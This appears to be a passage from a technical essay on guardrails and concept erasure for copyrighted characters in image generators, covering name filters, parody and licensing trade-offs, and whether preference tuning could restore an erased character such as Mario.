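The simplest guardrail is a list of banned words. Zhang and colleagues found that a list of 198 character names cut the share of prompts that produced a character from 82.6% to 3.0%. They compiled the list from the test prompts, so a low figure was almost guaranteed. Such a list can also block unrelated requests. Theirs includes Anna, Archie and Edgar, so it could block a user's request for a portrait of her sister Anna.

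It also includes Alice, Aladdin and Winnie the Pooh. Lewis Carroll's Alice and the Pooh of the 1926 book are free to use in the United States, while later details from Disney's films may still be protected. Erasing a character's name removes both the free version and the later details. Li, Fu and colleagues' method could be more precise, since the developer chooses a reference picture that defines the features to remove. A developer could choose a picture of Disney's Pooh in his red shirt and try to remove that version while keeping the bear from the book, though the researchers didn't attempt this.

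Parody is harder to accommodate because the audience has to recognize the target, so a parody of Disney can't use a substitute that nobody can identify as Mickey Mouse. Li, Fu and colleagues let the developer blend the character with its substitute in any proportion, and they note that some laws and platforms permit moderate similarity. But no single setting would suit every character. Minnie Mouse became easy to identify with only a little of the original mixed in, while Stitch needed much more. We also can't infer from a model's ability to identify the character whether a court would accept the parody.

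Removing politicians' faces raises a similar concern, because satire and news depend on showing them. A developer that does this to prevent deception also prevents ordinary political cartoons.

Licensing gives companies a reason to prefer guardrails to erasing characters from a model. When Disney agreed to license characters for Sora, OpenAI needed a model that could draw them. A company can switch off a name filter or an embedding swap for a paying partner, but if it had erased the character, it would have to keep a second model or train the model on the character again. None of these studies appears to have measured how many lawful pictures its method prevents.

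### Erasing before or after preference tuning

Suppose a developer erases Mario from an image generator and then tunes it on human votes. People who ask for Mario will usually prefer a picture of him to a substitute, so the generator should do badly on prompts that name him. Any picture of Mario it still produces would earn a high reward, and tuning would make such pictures more likely. No published study appears to have tested whether preference tuning brings erased characters back.

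The earlier formula for tuning gives a rough estimate of the possible effect. Suppose erasure has cut Mario's share from 95% to 5% on prompts that name him, and raters choose him over a substitute 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 2.2. With β at 0.85, optimal tuning multiplies his odds by about 13 and raises his share to 41%. If erasure had cut his share to 0.1%, the same tuning would raise it to only 1.3%.

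Deeper erasure also leaves reinforcement learning fewer images of the character to reward. If 5% of a model's images show Mario, a group of 24, the size that Ban and colleagues sampled, has a 71% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% show him, the chance is about 2%, so most groups would contain no Mario to reward. Direct preference optimization on a public dataset doesn't have this limit, because it trains on other generators' pictures.

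The KL penalty discourages Mario's return if the developer measures drift from the model after the erasure. If the reference is the model from before the erasure, the penalty pulls the generator back toward drawing him and could undo the erasure.

*Erase but Preserve* offers a little evidence on whether preference tuning rewards reproducing characters. Every erasure method lowered the images' visual-appeal scores, which come from the LAION predictor and reflect human taste. Losing the character can't be the main reason, because concept ablation removed more characters with an optimized anchor than with a general one, yet its images scored higher (5.01 compared with 4.74). Much of the drop therefore seems to come from damage to the picture, which tuning could repair without restoring the character. The predictor also doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't penalize a missing Mario the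 way a human voter would.

Erasing Mario after tuning avoids rewarding his return, but it may degrade some of what the tuning improved. The developer would also need to choose anchors again, because an anchor that was safe for the base model may no longer be safe if tuning has made Mario more common for "plumber."

A third option is to use preference training for the erasure too. A developer could add pairs in which the substitute beats Mario to the ordinary votes, so that the model is trained toward both goals at once. The text experiments by Chen, Brahman and colleagues showed that preference training can discourage copying if the uncopied version wins, and rewards that penalize copying have worked for images. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) applies preference-driven training to erasure.

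Whichever order a developer chooses, it should test for the character again at the end. Li, Xiong and colleagues argue that a model's safety needs checking throughout its life, not only right after an edit, though they didn't test preference tuning.

Guardrails outside the model's weights, such as prompt rewriting, survive tuning, but votes on their outputs can still affect the reward model. When a rewritten prompt produces a substitute character that loses the vote, the effect depends on which prompt the company stores. If it stores the user's original prompt, the reward model learns that a generic plumber is a poor answer to "Mario," which is true but works against the guardrail. If it stores the rewritten prompt, which the plumber matched, the reward model learns to penalize the generator for following the prompt. Excluding votes on rewritten prompts would avoid both problems but leave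 less training data.
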